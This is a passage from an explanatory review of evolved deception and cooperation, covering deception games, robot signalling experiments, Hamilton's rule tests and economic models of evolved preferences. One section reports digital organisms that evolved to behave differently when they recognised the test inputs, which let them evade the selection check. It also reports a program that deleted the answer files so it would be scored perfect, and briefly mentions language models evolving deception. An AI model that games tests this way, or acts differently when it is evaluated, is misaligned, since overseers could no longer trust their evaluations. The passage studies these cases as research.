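| Agents that interrogate and peer-punish | Yes | 28% / 49% | 77% / 16% |

Sarkadi and colleagues predicted that all four combinations with interrogation would restore cooperation under both strong and weaker imitation. Only one combination did, and only when agents always copied a strategy with a higher payoff.

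Separate interrogators and punishers probably fail because deceivers can invade a population of peer-punishers, and open defectors can invade a population of interrogators. Agents that both interrogate and peer-punish resist both kinds of invader. In a population of such agents, leakage reduces a lone deceiver's payoff by about 1.6, to 1.4, while the others earn 2.

The version with pool-punishment does worse, probably because its agents keep contributing 0.7 to the pool when there is nobody to punish. In this version, raising the penalty for deception helps only above 800, a thousand times its normal value.

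The recovery also depends on how skilled the deceivers are. With the normal penalty, the formulas imply that a lone deceiver can invade even the best-policed population once its skill exceeds about 0.69, because it then loses less through leakage than it saves by not contributing. Sarkadi and colleagues report that deception wins when skill approaches 1, with or without interrogators. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, since both parts of the cost are multiplied by 1 minus skill.

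It is less clear why the strength of imitation matters so much in the last row of the table when it barely changes the others. The weaker setting is still high (1,000, compared with infinity), so the recovery may depend on how agents choose between strategies with nearly equal payoffs. Even under strong imitation, the runs varied widely. The successful policing strategy averaged 74% of the population, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

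Sarkadi and colleagues take the results as support for decentralized regulation of public information, in which users investigate and penalize one another. The simulations support a narrower conclusion, because the policing they call centralized differs from the decentralized kind mainly in having a fixed cost. False information also does no harm in the model beyond the missing contribution, whereas people in a real community may act on a false report.

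In later models in this line of work, lying and checking still explicitly reduce an agent's payoff. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) uses a game that Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) introduced, with deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. Deceivers give up some payoff to deceive and face a penalty if exposed, while investigators give up some payoff to verify what others tell them.

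In all of these games, the researcher supplies the deceptive strategy, and selection only affects how common it becomes. More complex agents can develop their own ways to mislead. The robots with blue lights seem to have done this, and language models did so in *Evolving Deception* (2026).

### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Agents can also evolve to deceive the test that decides which of them survive. The best-known case comes from Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University. He worked with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. An organism that performs certain calculations on the numbers it receives gets to run faster, so it makes more copies of itself.

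*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Ofria studied how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. He tried to keep improvements in copying speed from confusing the results. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

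Copying speeds stayed level at first but then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the test but copied themselves faster everywhere else.

| Type of mutant | During the test | In the population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always faster than its parent | Copies faster | – | Deleted |
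| Never faster than its parent | Copies no faster | Copies no faster | Survives without an advantage |
| Faster except with the test numbers | Does not copy | Copies faster | Survives and spreads |

Ofria had meant to select against fast copying, but he selected only against fast copying in response to one set of numbers. Copying fast remained an advantage under all other conditions.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs that organisms normally received. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. Some organisms used the random inputs to perform the speed-boosting calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Because the system tested organisms only when they mutated, a lineage that passed once could presumably benefit until its next mutation. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds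 along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Organisms can evolve this behavior without knowing that they are being tested. A mutation only has to make copying depend on the input numbers, and the test then removes fast organisms that lack this dependence. The behavior resembles the second of four levels of deception proposed by the behavioral scientist Robert Mitchell. According to *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in mice, deception at this level is inborn and involuntary but occurs only in response to a particular stimulus, as when a mouse instinctively freezes after smelling a predator.

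The case is an anecdote reported by the experimenter. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90, and chose those they considered best. Everyone who submitted a chosen story became a co-author. Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, but the account omits how many populations evolved the trick and how long it took, and it includes no control populations. Ofria had told the story years earlier in Discover (2005), where he described the organisms as deciding to "play dead". That article shows that the story was not invented for the collection, but both accounts rely on Ofria's word.

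The sequence of fixes somewhat supports his explanation. If organisms were responding to the fixed numbers, removing those numbers should have made the test more effective, and it did. A controlled study would run many populations with fixed test inputs and many with random ones, then compare how often faster copying evolved in each group. The collection cannot show how common such cases are, because researchers submitted stories that had surprised them.

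### Deceiving peers and deceiving the selector

Many of the other stories Lehman and colleagues collected involve evolved programs that earned high scores without doing what the researchers wanted. In one, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers it was supposed to produce, and the scoring system then gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals. The programs were still visibly broken, so the researchers could find the problem by inspecting them. Ofria's organisms were harder to catch because they behaved differently during the test, and testing them again with the same numbers would only have confirmed the false result.

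Deception also spreads differently when the target is a test rather than other agents. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers do worse as they become more common, because they have fewer cooperators to exploit and may be easier to detect. Ofria's organisms did not exploit one another, and the test worked the same way no matter how many of them could pass it, so nothing prevented the trick from spreading through the whole population until he changed the test.

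Deception between agents and deception of a test have different remedies. High relatedness or group-level selection can keep agents from deceiving one another, but neither favors agents that behave the same way in a test as outside it. If a colony's test score determines whether it reproduces, all its members gain from a trick that raises the score, and a colony whose members cooperate well may be better at carrying out the trick.

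## Robot experiments on misleading and hidden signals

In theory, high relatedness or group-level selection should keep agents from misleading one another. The blue-light experiments test this directly by varying relatedness and the level of selection independently. Unlike the games above, these experiments had no ready-made deceptive strategy, because the researchers had not built in a use for the light.

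### A light with no built-in use

All the signaling studies use the arena described at the beginning, where a robot cannot tell food from poison until it drives onto the paper disc under either one. Emitting blue light carries no direct penalty, but a robot that reveals the food may lose its place there to a competitor.

Two of the controller's ten inputs register contact with food or poison, and they fade to about a third of their strength in the second after the robot leaves the disc. The other eight come from the camera and give the amount of red and blue light in each of four quadrants. Of the 30 connection weights, ten determine when the robot lights up, and eight others determine how it moves when it sees blue light. A mutation can therefore change how a robot signals without changing how it responds. The light becomes useful only if robots separately evolve to light up in a particular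 place and to move the right way when they see blue.

### Clones and strangers

Floreano and colleagues tested colonies of clones and colonies of unrelated robots under both individual-level and colony-level selection. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times with working lights and 20 times with the lights disabled, so the difference between the two sets of runs measures the effect of signaling on a colony.

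| Colony | Selection | Foraging without lights | Effect of lights on foraging | Time spent shining when at the poison* | Runs that switched signals* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Best | Better | 82% | 0 |
| Clones | Individuals | Middle | Better | 18% | 3 |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Worst | Better | 24% | 1 |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Middle | Worse | – | – |

*These columns refer to runs in which robots used the light to mark the poison. The last column counts the runs in which they switched to marking the food in the last 200 generations.

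The three improvements ranged from 7% to 17%, and the one loss was 4.7%, according to *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), the doctoral thesis of Mitri, one of the researchers.

Either high relatedness or colony-level selection was enough to produce useful signals. If a robot lights up at the food and loses its spot to a clone, the clone carries the same genome, so that genome is no less likely to be passed on. When whole colonies of unrelated robots reproduce, a signaler benefits because its signals raise the colony's average performance. Only in the last treatment did robots compete individually to reproduce while their signals helped robots with different genomes.

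With the lights disabled, however, colony-level selection among unrelated robots produced the worst foragers of the four treatments. Floreano and colleagues attribute the differences between treatments to how efficiently selection worked. When a whole colony reproduces, its poor foragers pass on their genomes along with the good ones, and in a colony of unrelated robots those genomes can differ a lot.

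### Two useful codes

The useful signals took two forms. Among clones selected as colonies, robots in 12 runs mostly lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs, they mostly lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both arrangements help robots find food, but colonies that marked the food scored about 32% higher. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep signaling for as long as it feeds, and because its blue light stays visible when the crowd around the food blocks the food's red light.

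None of these eight runs switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. In a colony that avoided blue light, a robot that started to shine at the food would drive the others away from the food. The colony would do worse until both the signal and the response to it had changed. In the two treatments where robots at the poison shone only about a fifth of the time, switching would have hurt the colony less, and four runs did switch.

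Chance therefore strongly influenced which code a population used. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) again found that separate populations of simulated robots evolved different communication strategies. When tested alone, populations with the more complex strategy were less efficient than those with the simpler one, but they did better when the 20 populations competed with each other.

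### Light as an accidental clue

When unrelated robots were selected individually, they emitted blue light mostly when far from the food in all 20 runs, yet in 17 of those runs robots still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues proposed that the robots acquired this habit while they still emitted light at random, when blue light was a useful cue to the food, and kept it after selection began to favor emitting light elsewhere. Consistent with this explanation, the attraction declined significantly over the last 200 generations.

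In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process generation by generation. They used only unrelated robots selected individually, with a slightly larger controller of 33 weights. In their first experiment, the robots could not control their lights, which came on with a probability of 0.5 at every time step. From the third generation on, there was significantly more blue light near the food than elsewhere in the arena because more robots were there. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

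To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quadrants of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained. They did this at every time step until the robot reached the food, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quadrant, the second brightest and so on. With these four proportions written as p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about where the food is equals

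H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),

and the information in the light is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

If the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant, all four proportions are 0.25, H equals ln 4 and I is 0. If the food is always in the brightest quadrant, H is 0 and I is 1. An I of 0.12 could mean, for example, that the food is in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. A robot that followed the light would then pick the right quadrant about twice as often as one that guessed.

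The index I does not register whether the light points toward the food or away from it. It would also be 1 if the food were always in the darkest quadrant, which is reasonable for a measure of information, because a robot that always headed for that quadrant would find the food. A high value therefore shows only that the light predicts where the food is, and the robots' behavior has to be examined to see whether they use it correctly.

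### How the robots came to hide the food

In the second experiment, the robots' genomes again controlled the light. At first the robots shone their lights about half the time, wherever they were, so the early generations resembled those of the first experiment, but the later ones did not.

| Generation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots shone about half the time everywhere |
| 16 | Information about the food peaked at 0.12 |
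| 22 | Information fell below the level of the random-light experiment and stayed below it |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stopped rising and began to fall |
| 52 | Robots had come to shine less near the food than near the poison or elsewhere |
| 50 to 100 | Information leveled off above zero |

The robots' light at first gave more information about where the food was because the robots were getting better at finding it. Each robot that stayed at the food and shone half the time made the food easier for competitors to find. Robots that shone less there kept their places longer, so their genomes spread and the light became a less reliable sign of food.

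But the robots never completely stopped emitting light near the food, and they remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end of the experiment. Mitri and colleagues measured attraction by placing a robot 35 cm from a stationary robot with its light on, in each of two directions, and checking half a second later whether it had moved closer or farther away. The attraction score is the share of tests in which the robot approached minus the share in which it retreated. It averaged 0.06 from generation 36 onward, compared with 0.2 when robots emitted light at random.

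The researchers explain the remaining light by a feedback between signaling and response. When other robots are strongly attracted to blue light, a robot that shines at the food attracts competitors and loses points. Selection against shining is then strong, and the light becomes less informative. Robots gain less by following it, so attraction weakens. A robot that shines at the food now attracts fewer competitors and loses little, so selection against shining weakens too. Mutation keeps producing robots that shine at the food, and eventually selection removes them only as fast as they appear.

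The timing in the table fits this account, since attraction began to fall 20 generations after information did. The direct evidence is weaker. Mitri and colleagues estimated the strength of selection from how closely a robot's score was related to how often it shone near the food. Selection against shining was stronger when attraction was stronger, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

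In a further experiment, Mitri and colleagues cut the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their normal values halfway through the run. The balance described above would predict about a hundredth as much light near the food if selection against shining stayed constant, or about a tenth if selection weakened in proportion to the light. The frequency of shining near the food fell by only a third, from 12% to 8% of the time. One possible reason is that selection against the remaining light was almost zero, so each population kept whatever habits it happened to have. That would also explain why the frequency of shining varied more with the lower mutation rate. But 250 generations may also have been too few to reach a new balance.

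The light did not become less informative in this experiment either. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food. Although each robot emitted less light, the group as a whole still revealed as much about the food's location as before.

When selection is this weak, robots with different habits can coexist. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Responses to blue light also varied, with about a third of robots repelled by it and another third more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. A test of a few robots from such a population could easily suggest that all of them stayed dark near the food, or that many lit up there.

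Mitri suggests that the same feedback may operate wherever one behavior evolves to suppress another. For example, if policing makes cheating rare, policing has less benefit, and both may persist at low levels. She also thinks this feedback could explain why signals vary so much in animal species whose members have conflicting interests.

### Concealment or deception

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues called the unrelated robots' strategy deceptive. Two years later, Mitri wrote in her thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but were concealing information. Deception and concealment are different behaviors. Ravens have been known to deceive rivals by leading them to empty food caches, whereas a bird that finds food and does not call only conceals information.

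Some evidence supports the original description. The robots shone more in places without food than at the food, and other robots were still attracted to the light. Colonies of unrelated robots also did worse with lights than without them, as one would expect if the lights misled robots.

Most of the later evidence suggests that the robots evolved to conceal the food. Mitri and colleagues report that light emission fell most steeply near the food, whereas a population evolving to lure competitors away should have emitted more light away from the food. It is also unclear what a robot would gain by luring others away. It would have to leave the food itself, so it could not use the space it kept free there. It also competes with 999 other robots for a place in the next generation, so holding back a few rivals in its own group would hardly improve its rank.

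The light was also still a slightly useful guide to the food, even though robots mostly shone elsewhere. The food disc covers only about 2.4% of the arena, but with an average score of 0.29, a robot spends roughly 30% of its time there, so on average about three of ten robots are on the disc. If each of them shines 13% of the time, the disc still has more light per square meter than the rest of the arena, even if the other seven shine constantly.

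Mitri traced the poorer foraging of colonies with lights to the 2.3% of robots that responded most strongly to blue light, whether they were attracted or repelled. These robots scored 0.01 on average, while robots anywhere in the wide range between these two extremes did about equally well. If moderately attracted robots do about as well as indifferent ones, the lights can't be misleading them much.

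However, this explanation covers less than half the loss. If 2.3% of the robots scored 0.01 instead of 0.29, the average would fall by about 2%, not 4.7%. The two figures come from slightly different periods of evolution, so they may not match exactly. The extreme robots also may not be victims of deception. A mutation that makes a robot race toward blue light has no effect when the lights are disabled, but it can ruin the robot's foraging when they are on, even if no other robot is trying to attract it.

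The evidence best supports the conclusion that selection favored hiding the food. Selection may also have favored some misleading light. A more direct test of this would turn off evolved robots' lights only when they are away from the food. If other robots then found the food faster, the distant lights had been functionally deceptive.

Yong (2009) reported the second study under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, which fits the first study better, although the article itself describes robots becoming "more secretive". Each robot's weights stayed fixed throughout its life and only the population changed, so the popular claim that the robots learned to lie is wrong about learning. It is also wrong about lying, because a robot that sits at the food with its light off has not sent a false signal.

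### Relatedness and reliable signals

The two-by-two experiment compared only clones and strangers. Earlier simulations had suggested that kinship also keeps signals honest between these extremes, but they did not isolate its effect. In her review, Mitri describes two studies from the 1990s in which stable communication evolved when offspring stayed near their parents. Di Paolo (1999) objected that other features of the spatial layout might have been responsible.

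In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) set relatedness at five levels by mixing clones in different proportions. They used 100 groups of eight robots, with room for only six at the food, and always applied selection at the individual level. Relatedness is the probability that the receiver of a signal is a clone of its sender. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, the sender is one of the clones with probability 7/8, and the receiver is then another clone with probability 6/7, so relatedness is 0.75. Groups with clones in proportions of 6:1:1 and 3:3:2 have a relatedness of 0.54 and 0.25.

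They measured reliability with the same formula as information, but left out the moments when a robot could see no blue light. Reliability therefore measures how well the light indicates where the food is when a robot can see it. In a set of runs with clones that Mitri reports in her thesis, information averaged 0.16 and reliability averaged 0.36. A value of 0.36 is about what the formula gives if the food is in the brightest quadrant nearly three quarters of the time.

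After 500 generations, with 30 runs at each level of relatedness, higher relatedness was correlated with more reliable signals (0.58) and more food collected (0.64). As relatedness increased, robots shone more near the food and less everywhere else. Performance improved up to a relatedness of 0.75, but groups of clones did no better than groups at that level.

Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots that could shine but could not see blue, to test whether relatedness also improved foraging independently of light. Relatedness made no significant difference to these robots' performance, so its effect in the main experiment must have depended on the robots seeing each other's lights.

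Unrelated robots performed significantly worse than these blind robots, and their light was less reliable. Mitri and colleagues attribute both differences to the suppression of accidental information. Suppression explains the less reliable light, since blind robots could not follow the light and so had no reason to hide the food. But it cannot explain the difference in performance, because blind robots could not use the information either. Seeing the light must itself have harmed performance, as in the earlier comparison with disabled lights.

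### Why counting signals is misleading

Biologists often estimate how honest a signal is from how frequently animals produce it, because they cannot easily measure what a receiver perceives. This shortcut could be tested in the robots. A good measure of honesty should be higher in groups that forage better, at least when the members have common interests. The table shows how each measure correlated with performance across the 30 runs at each level of relatedness. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant.

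| Relatedness | Frequency, free light | Reliability, free light | Frequency, costly light | Reliability, costly light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative | None | Negative | Positive |
| 0.25 | None | Positive | Negative | None |
| 0.54 | None | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 0.75 | None | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 1 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |

When shining carried no penalty, related robots did not shine significantly more overall than unrelated ones, but they shone in more useful places. A group that shines only at the food may shine much less often than one that shines constantly everywhere and still give a far more useful signal, because constant light gives little information about the food beyond showing where the robots happen to gather.

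Among clones, the correlation between signaling frequency and performance was 0.88. Part of this correlation may arise because robots that reach the food early spend more time there with their lights on. Good foraging would then cause frequent signaling as well as result from it.

In one version of the experiment, Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for every time step in which a robot emitted light. This penalty made signaling frequency a better guide to performance at moderate and high relatedness, presumably because selection removed light that did not help relatives. Without the penalty, signal reliability correlated with performance significantly more strongly than frequency did only at relatedness levels of 0.54 and 0.75. With the penalty, it did so only among unrelated robots.

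Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed groups, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls when they live with relatives. Biologists interpret both the weaker begging and the more frequent calling as signs of honesty. Extra begging takes food from nestmates, whereas extra alarm calls protect neighbors, so researchers can learn little about honesty from the number of signals until they know who benefits from them.

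### A robot test of Hamilton's rule

Robots that reveal food help other robots, but how much they help depends on how many robots are already there. In an arena with six places, the seventh robot to arrive is a bigger problem for the signaler than the third. This makes it hard to say exactly when Hamilton's rule predicts an honest signal. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this difficulty in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* by using a task in which they could set the cost and benefit.

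The experiment simulated small wheeled robots called Alice, each 2 cm wide and 4 cm high, in groups of eight. The robots had to find food items and push them to the white wall of an arena whose other three walls were black. An output of each robot's neural network determined whether it kept the points for an item or shared them. A robot that kept them received c, while one that shared them gave up c and the other seven divided a total of b equally.

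Suppose c is 1 and b is 4. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, a clone that shares an item loses 1 point, and its six copies receive 4/7 of a point each, or 3.4 in total. Its genome gains a net 2.4 points. In a group of unrelated robots, all 4 points go to competing genomes, and the sharer's genome loses 1.

Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and tested each of the 25 combinations in 20 populations of 1,600 robots. A robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its score. According to Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when relatedness (r) is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b).

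In every case, after 500 generations, robots shared most of their food when relatedness was above the ratio and very little when it was below. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed close to the initial 50%, but a standardized measure of variance between populations was more than ten times as high as in the other treatments. This would be expected if sharing neither helped nor hurt a genome and the amount of sharing drifted by chance.

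At the lowest ratio, 0.01, a shared item was worth 100 times as much to the rest of the group as a kept item was to its owner. Robots with a relatedness of 0.25 or higher shared almost everything. Even with this large benefit to the group, unrelated robots shared almost nothing, and so gave up about 99% of the points they could have had.

MIT Technology Review (2011) noted that some researchers were skeptical of the study. One reason for caution is that the scoring rule contains the cost and benefit from Hamilton's inequality, so the inequality ought to hold in the experiment.

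The experiment tests whether the rule holds when the link between genes and behavior is complicated. Derivations of the rule usually assume that mutations have small effects that do not depend on other genes. In tests at the end of two treatments, a single mutation of medium size changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25% in over 40% of cases. In almost 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on whether the robot carried another mutation. Sharing still evolved where the original rule predicted it would.

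Waibel and colleagues kept one of the rule's usual assumptions, that costs and benefits add up. The value of a shared item did not depend on how many other robots were sharing. In nature, the benefit of helping often depends on what others do, as it did for the robots with blue lights. Their signals were more reliable when relatedness was higher, but the cost of revealing the food changed as the robots evolved, so the researchers could not compare reliability with a threshold fixed in advance.

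## Economic models in which preferences evolve

Evolution directly set the weights that made the robots share food, so the robots had no preferences of their own. Economists have studied models in which evolution instead sets agents' preferences and the agents choose their own actions. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its preferences, but the number of copies it leaves depends only on its material payoff, such as food or money. An agent that cares about its partner may give up some of that payoff, and selection determines whether agents like it survive.

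In their survey of this work, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) credit Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari with the influential formal version, published in 1992 and later known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In Güth and Yaari's example, two players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity became evolutionarily stable.

These models are mathematical versions of an outer loop that searches over drives. They have no real inner loop, because their agents are assumed to have already reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can better satisfy its preferences by changing only its own action. The models therefore show which drives selection would favor in agents that pursue them perfectly.

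### Altruism in one game and spite in another

Suppose two agents each choose how much effort to make. If agent i chooses x_i and its partner chooses x_j, agent i receives

x_i(k x_j + m − x_i).

The number m is the basic return on effort, and subtracting x_i makes each further unit of effort less productive. The number k, between −1 and 1, determines how the partner's effort affects the return. It is positive if the two help each other, as when digging a well together, and negative if they get in each other's way, as when fishing in the same pond.

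Each agent maximizes its own payoff plus *a* times its partner's payoff. An agent is altruistic if *a* is positive and spiteful if *a* is negative. Selection acts on *a*, and its stable value can be derived in four steps.

1. Agent i increases its effort until a little more would no longer increase the sum it maximizes. This happens when m + k(1 + a_i)x_j − 2x_i = 0.
2. The partner knows agent i's weight and chooses its own effort in the same way. Each extra unit of effort by agent i therefore changes the partner's effort by k(1 + a_j)/2.
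3. Selection counts only agent i's own payoff. An extra unit of effort changes that payoff directly by m + k x_j − 2x_i, which equals −a_i k x_j according to step 1. It also changes the payoff by k x_i for each unit by which the partner's effort changes. The best weight makes the two effects cancel out, so a_i k x_j = k²(1 + a_j)x_i/2.
4. If everyone has the same weight, the efforts are equal too, and the condition becomes a = k(1 + a)/2. Solving for a gives

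a = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight is about +0.33 if k is 0.5 and −0.2 if k is −0.5. If k is 0, neither agent affects the other and the stable weight is 0. The table shows payoffs for m = 6.

| | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the partner's payoff | +0.33 | −0.20 |
| Payoff when everyone is selfish | 16.00 | 5.76 |
| Payoff of a lone agent with the stable weight among selfish agents | 16.07 | 5.78 |
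| Payoff of the selfish agent it meets | 16.74 | 5.61 |
| Payoff when everyone has the stable weight | 16.88 | 5.63 |

The same search produces altruism in one game and spite in the other, although only the sign of k differs. Altruism raises everyone's payoff, while spite lowers it. Neither population reaches the highest payoff that two equal agents could both get, which is 18 in the first game and 6 in the second. Reaching it would take a weight of 1, but a selfish agent could exploit such a population, getting 18.37 in the first game.

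These signs agree with the published results. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the outcome depends on whether more effort by one agent makes the other want to work more or less, which k determines in this game. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bester and Güth found that altruism is stable when agents' actions benefit each other. Bolle (2000), in *Is Altruism Evolutionarily Stable? And Envy and Malevolence?*, and Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, extended the model to actions that harm the other agent, in which case spite can be stable.

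Bester and Güth compared altruism with self-interest. If the weight in the example could not go below zero, selection at k = −0.5 would leave it at zero, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the game favors selfishness rather than spite.

### How a preference can raise its owner's payoff

In both games, the evolved weight makes an agent work harder than a selfish one would. In the first game, a lone altruist among selfish agents raises its effort from 4 to 4.36, and its partner responds by raising its own from 4 to 4.09, which benefits the altruist. In the second game, a lone spiteful agent among selfish agents raises its effort from 2.4 to 2.53, and its partner responds by lowering its own from 2.4 to 2.37, which leaves more for the spiteful agent.

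A selfish agent has already chosen the best effort for itself given what its partner does, so slightly more effort barely lowers its payoff. The partner's response more than makes up for this loss, so even a small departure from selfishness can benefit the agent. Alger and Weibull conclude in their survey that evolution destabilizes selfishness in virtually all games when agents know each other's preferences.

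The altruist gets less than the selfish partner it meets, 16.07 compared with 16.74. It can spread only because most selfish agents in a large population meet each other and get 16. In a population of just those two agents, the altruist would lose. The spiteful agent would not, because it gets more than both its partner and the average selfish agent. Although its preference is spiteful, its extra effort would count as selfish in Hamilton's classification.

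### Hidden preferences

If agents cannot see each other's preferences, they cannot respond to them. An altruist with a weight of 0.33 that enters the selfish population at k = 0.5 still works harder, but its partner's effort stays at 4. The altruist gets 15.89, less than the 16 that selfish agents get. In the other game, a spiteful agent gets 5.75, compared with 5.76 for selfish agents. Selfishness is now stable, and it can also replace either of the evolved weights. A selfish agent among altruists gets 17.02, while the altruists get 16.88.

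Possajennikov accordingly found that only selfish preferences are stable when agents lack this information. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion for a much wider range of games, provided that society divides into many groups for each interaction. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that when matching is random and preferences are hidden, agents end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as selfish agents would.

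Real agents would probably have partial information. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can matter if it fully reveals the other agent's preferences. Suppose everyone defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a few mutants prefer to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return. Two mutants can cooperate when they recognize each other, and otherwise they defect. They lose nothing against the rest of the population, so they have an advantage even if recognition is rare. Pardo (2017) showed in *A Note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often agents receive it. With such a signal, every equilibrium in which a lone deviator would do strictly worse remains stable.

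In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated agents with full information about one another. Each agent inherits a number δ between 0 and 1 and maximizes (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's. The payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. An agent is willing to return cooperation if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S) and refuses to cooperate with a defector if δ is below (P − S)/(T − S).

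An agent that meets both conditions is a conditional cooperator, even though nobody programmed that strategy. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the two limits are 0.1 and 0.2. An agent with a δ of 0.15 cooperates with those who care enough to cooperate in return and defects against selfish agents. Such agents can exist only if T − R is smaller than P − S. With the other payoffs as above, this means R must be greater than 4. In Salahshour and Couzin's Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, cooperation evolved when R was above 4. Agents with a high δ both gave and received more cooperation.

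Salahshour and Couzin call the ability to recognize other agents' preferences crucial, but that ability also needs to be hard to fool. In the effort game, a selfish agent that convinced altruists it was one of them would get the same 17.02 as one whose preferences were hidden. Selection would therefore favor selfish agents that imitate altruists convincingly, much as it favored the cheats in McNally and Jackson's model. Salahshour and Couzin's δ cannot be negative, so their simulations could not have produced a spiteful preference.

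### When like meets like

Hidden preferences can still evolve away from selfishness if agents with the same preferences meet more often than chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, analyzed this case for a very large population, with few restrictions on which preferences could arise. The preferences that proved stable were a mixture of self-interest and a kind of morality. An agent that chooses x while its partner chooses y maximizes

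(1 − κ) × payoff(x, y) + κ × payoff(x, x).

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. Selection favors a κ equal to σ, the assortment among agents when the mutant type is rare. With random matching, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable.

This is because a rare mutant meets another mutant, which acts the same way, with probability σ, and otherwise meets a resident. Its average payoff is therefore the expression above with κ replaced by σ. If residents already maximize that expression, a mutant can't do better by acting differently.

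In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, agents always defect if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if κ is at least 2/3. When κ = 1/2, the value for siblings, Alger and Weibull's formula gives a 2/3 chance of cooperating. A small amount of assortment can therefore leave behavior unchanged.

Assortment makes agents considerate in both versions of the effort game, whereas visible preferences made them spiteful when k was −0.5. If σ is one half, agents behave as if they gave their partner's payoff a weight of +0.5. At k = 0.5, they raise their effort from 4 to 4.8, and everyone's payoff rises from 16 to 17.28. At k = −0.5, they reduce their effort from 2.4 to 2.18, and their payoff rises from 5.76 to 5.95.

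This morality differs from altruism, though agents with the two preferences could be indistinguishable in the effort game. Suppose two agents gain only if they choose the same meeting place, and one place is better for both. An altruist that expects its partner at the worse place will go there too. A fully moral agent will still go to the better place, because that would be best if both did it. If its partner does go to the worse place, neither gains anything.

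### Altruism and spite in group contests

Assortment cannot be negative in Alger and Weibull's model because the population is so large. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, used a small population, where harming rivals can benefit an agent even if agents can't see each other's preferences. Two groups of n agents compete for a prize worth Q to each member of the winning group. A group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Each agent's effort lowers its own payoff whether or not its group wins, so it has an incentive to leave the work to others.

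An agent gives its teammates' payoffs a weight of a and its rivals' payoffs a weight of −s. Selection compares its payoff with the average of the other 2n − 1 agents. When it raises its group's chance of winning, n − 1 teammates gain and n rivals lose. The gains and losses cancel except for one rival's loss, which lowers the others' average slightly. Selection therefore favors a little more effort than selfish agents would make, and agents make that effort if their weights satisfy

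(n − 1)a + ns = 1/(2n − 1).

Many combinations of a and s satisfy this condition, including altruism without spite and spite without altruism. The table shows these two extremes, with effort given as a share of the prize Q.

| Agents per group | Selfish effort | Stable effort | Altruism if there is no spite | Spite if there is no altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
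| 3 | 8.3% | 10.0% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.6% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The additional effort is wasted, because both groups make it and each still wins half the time.

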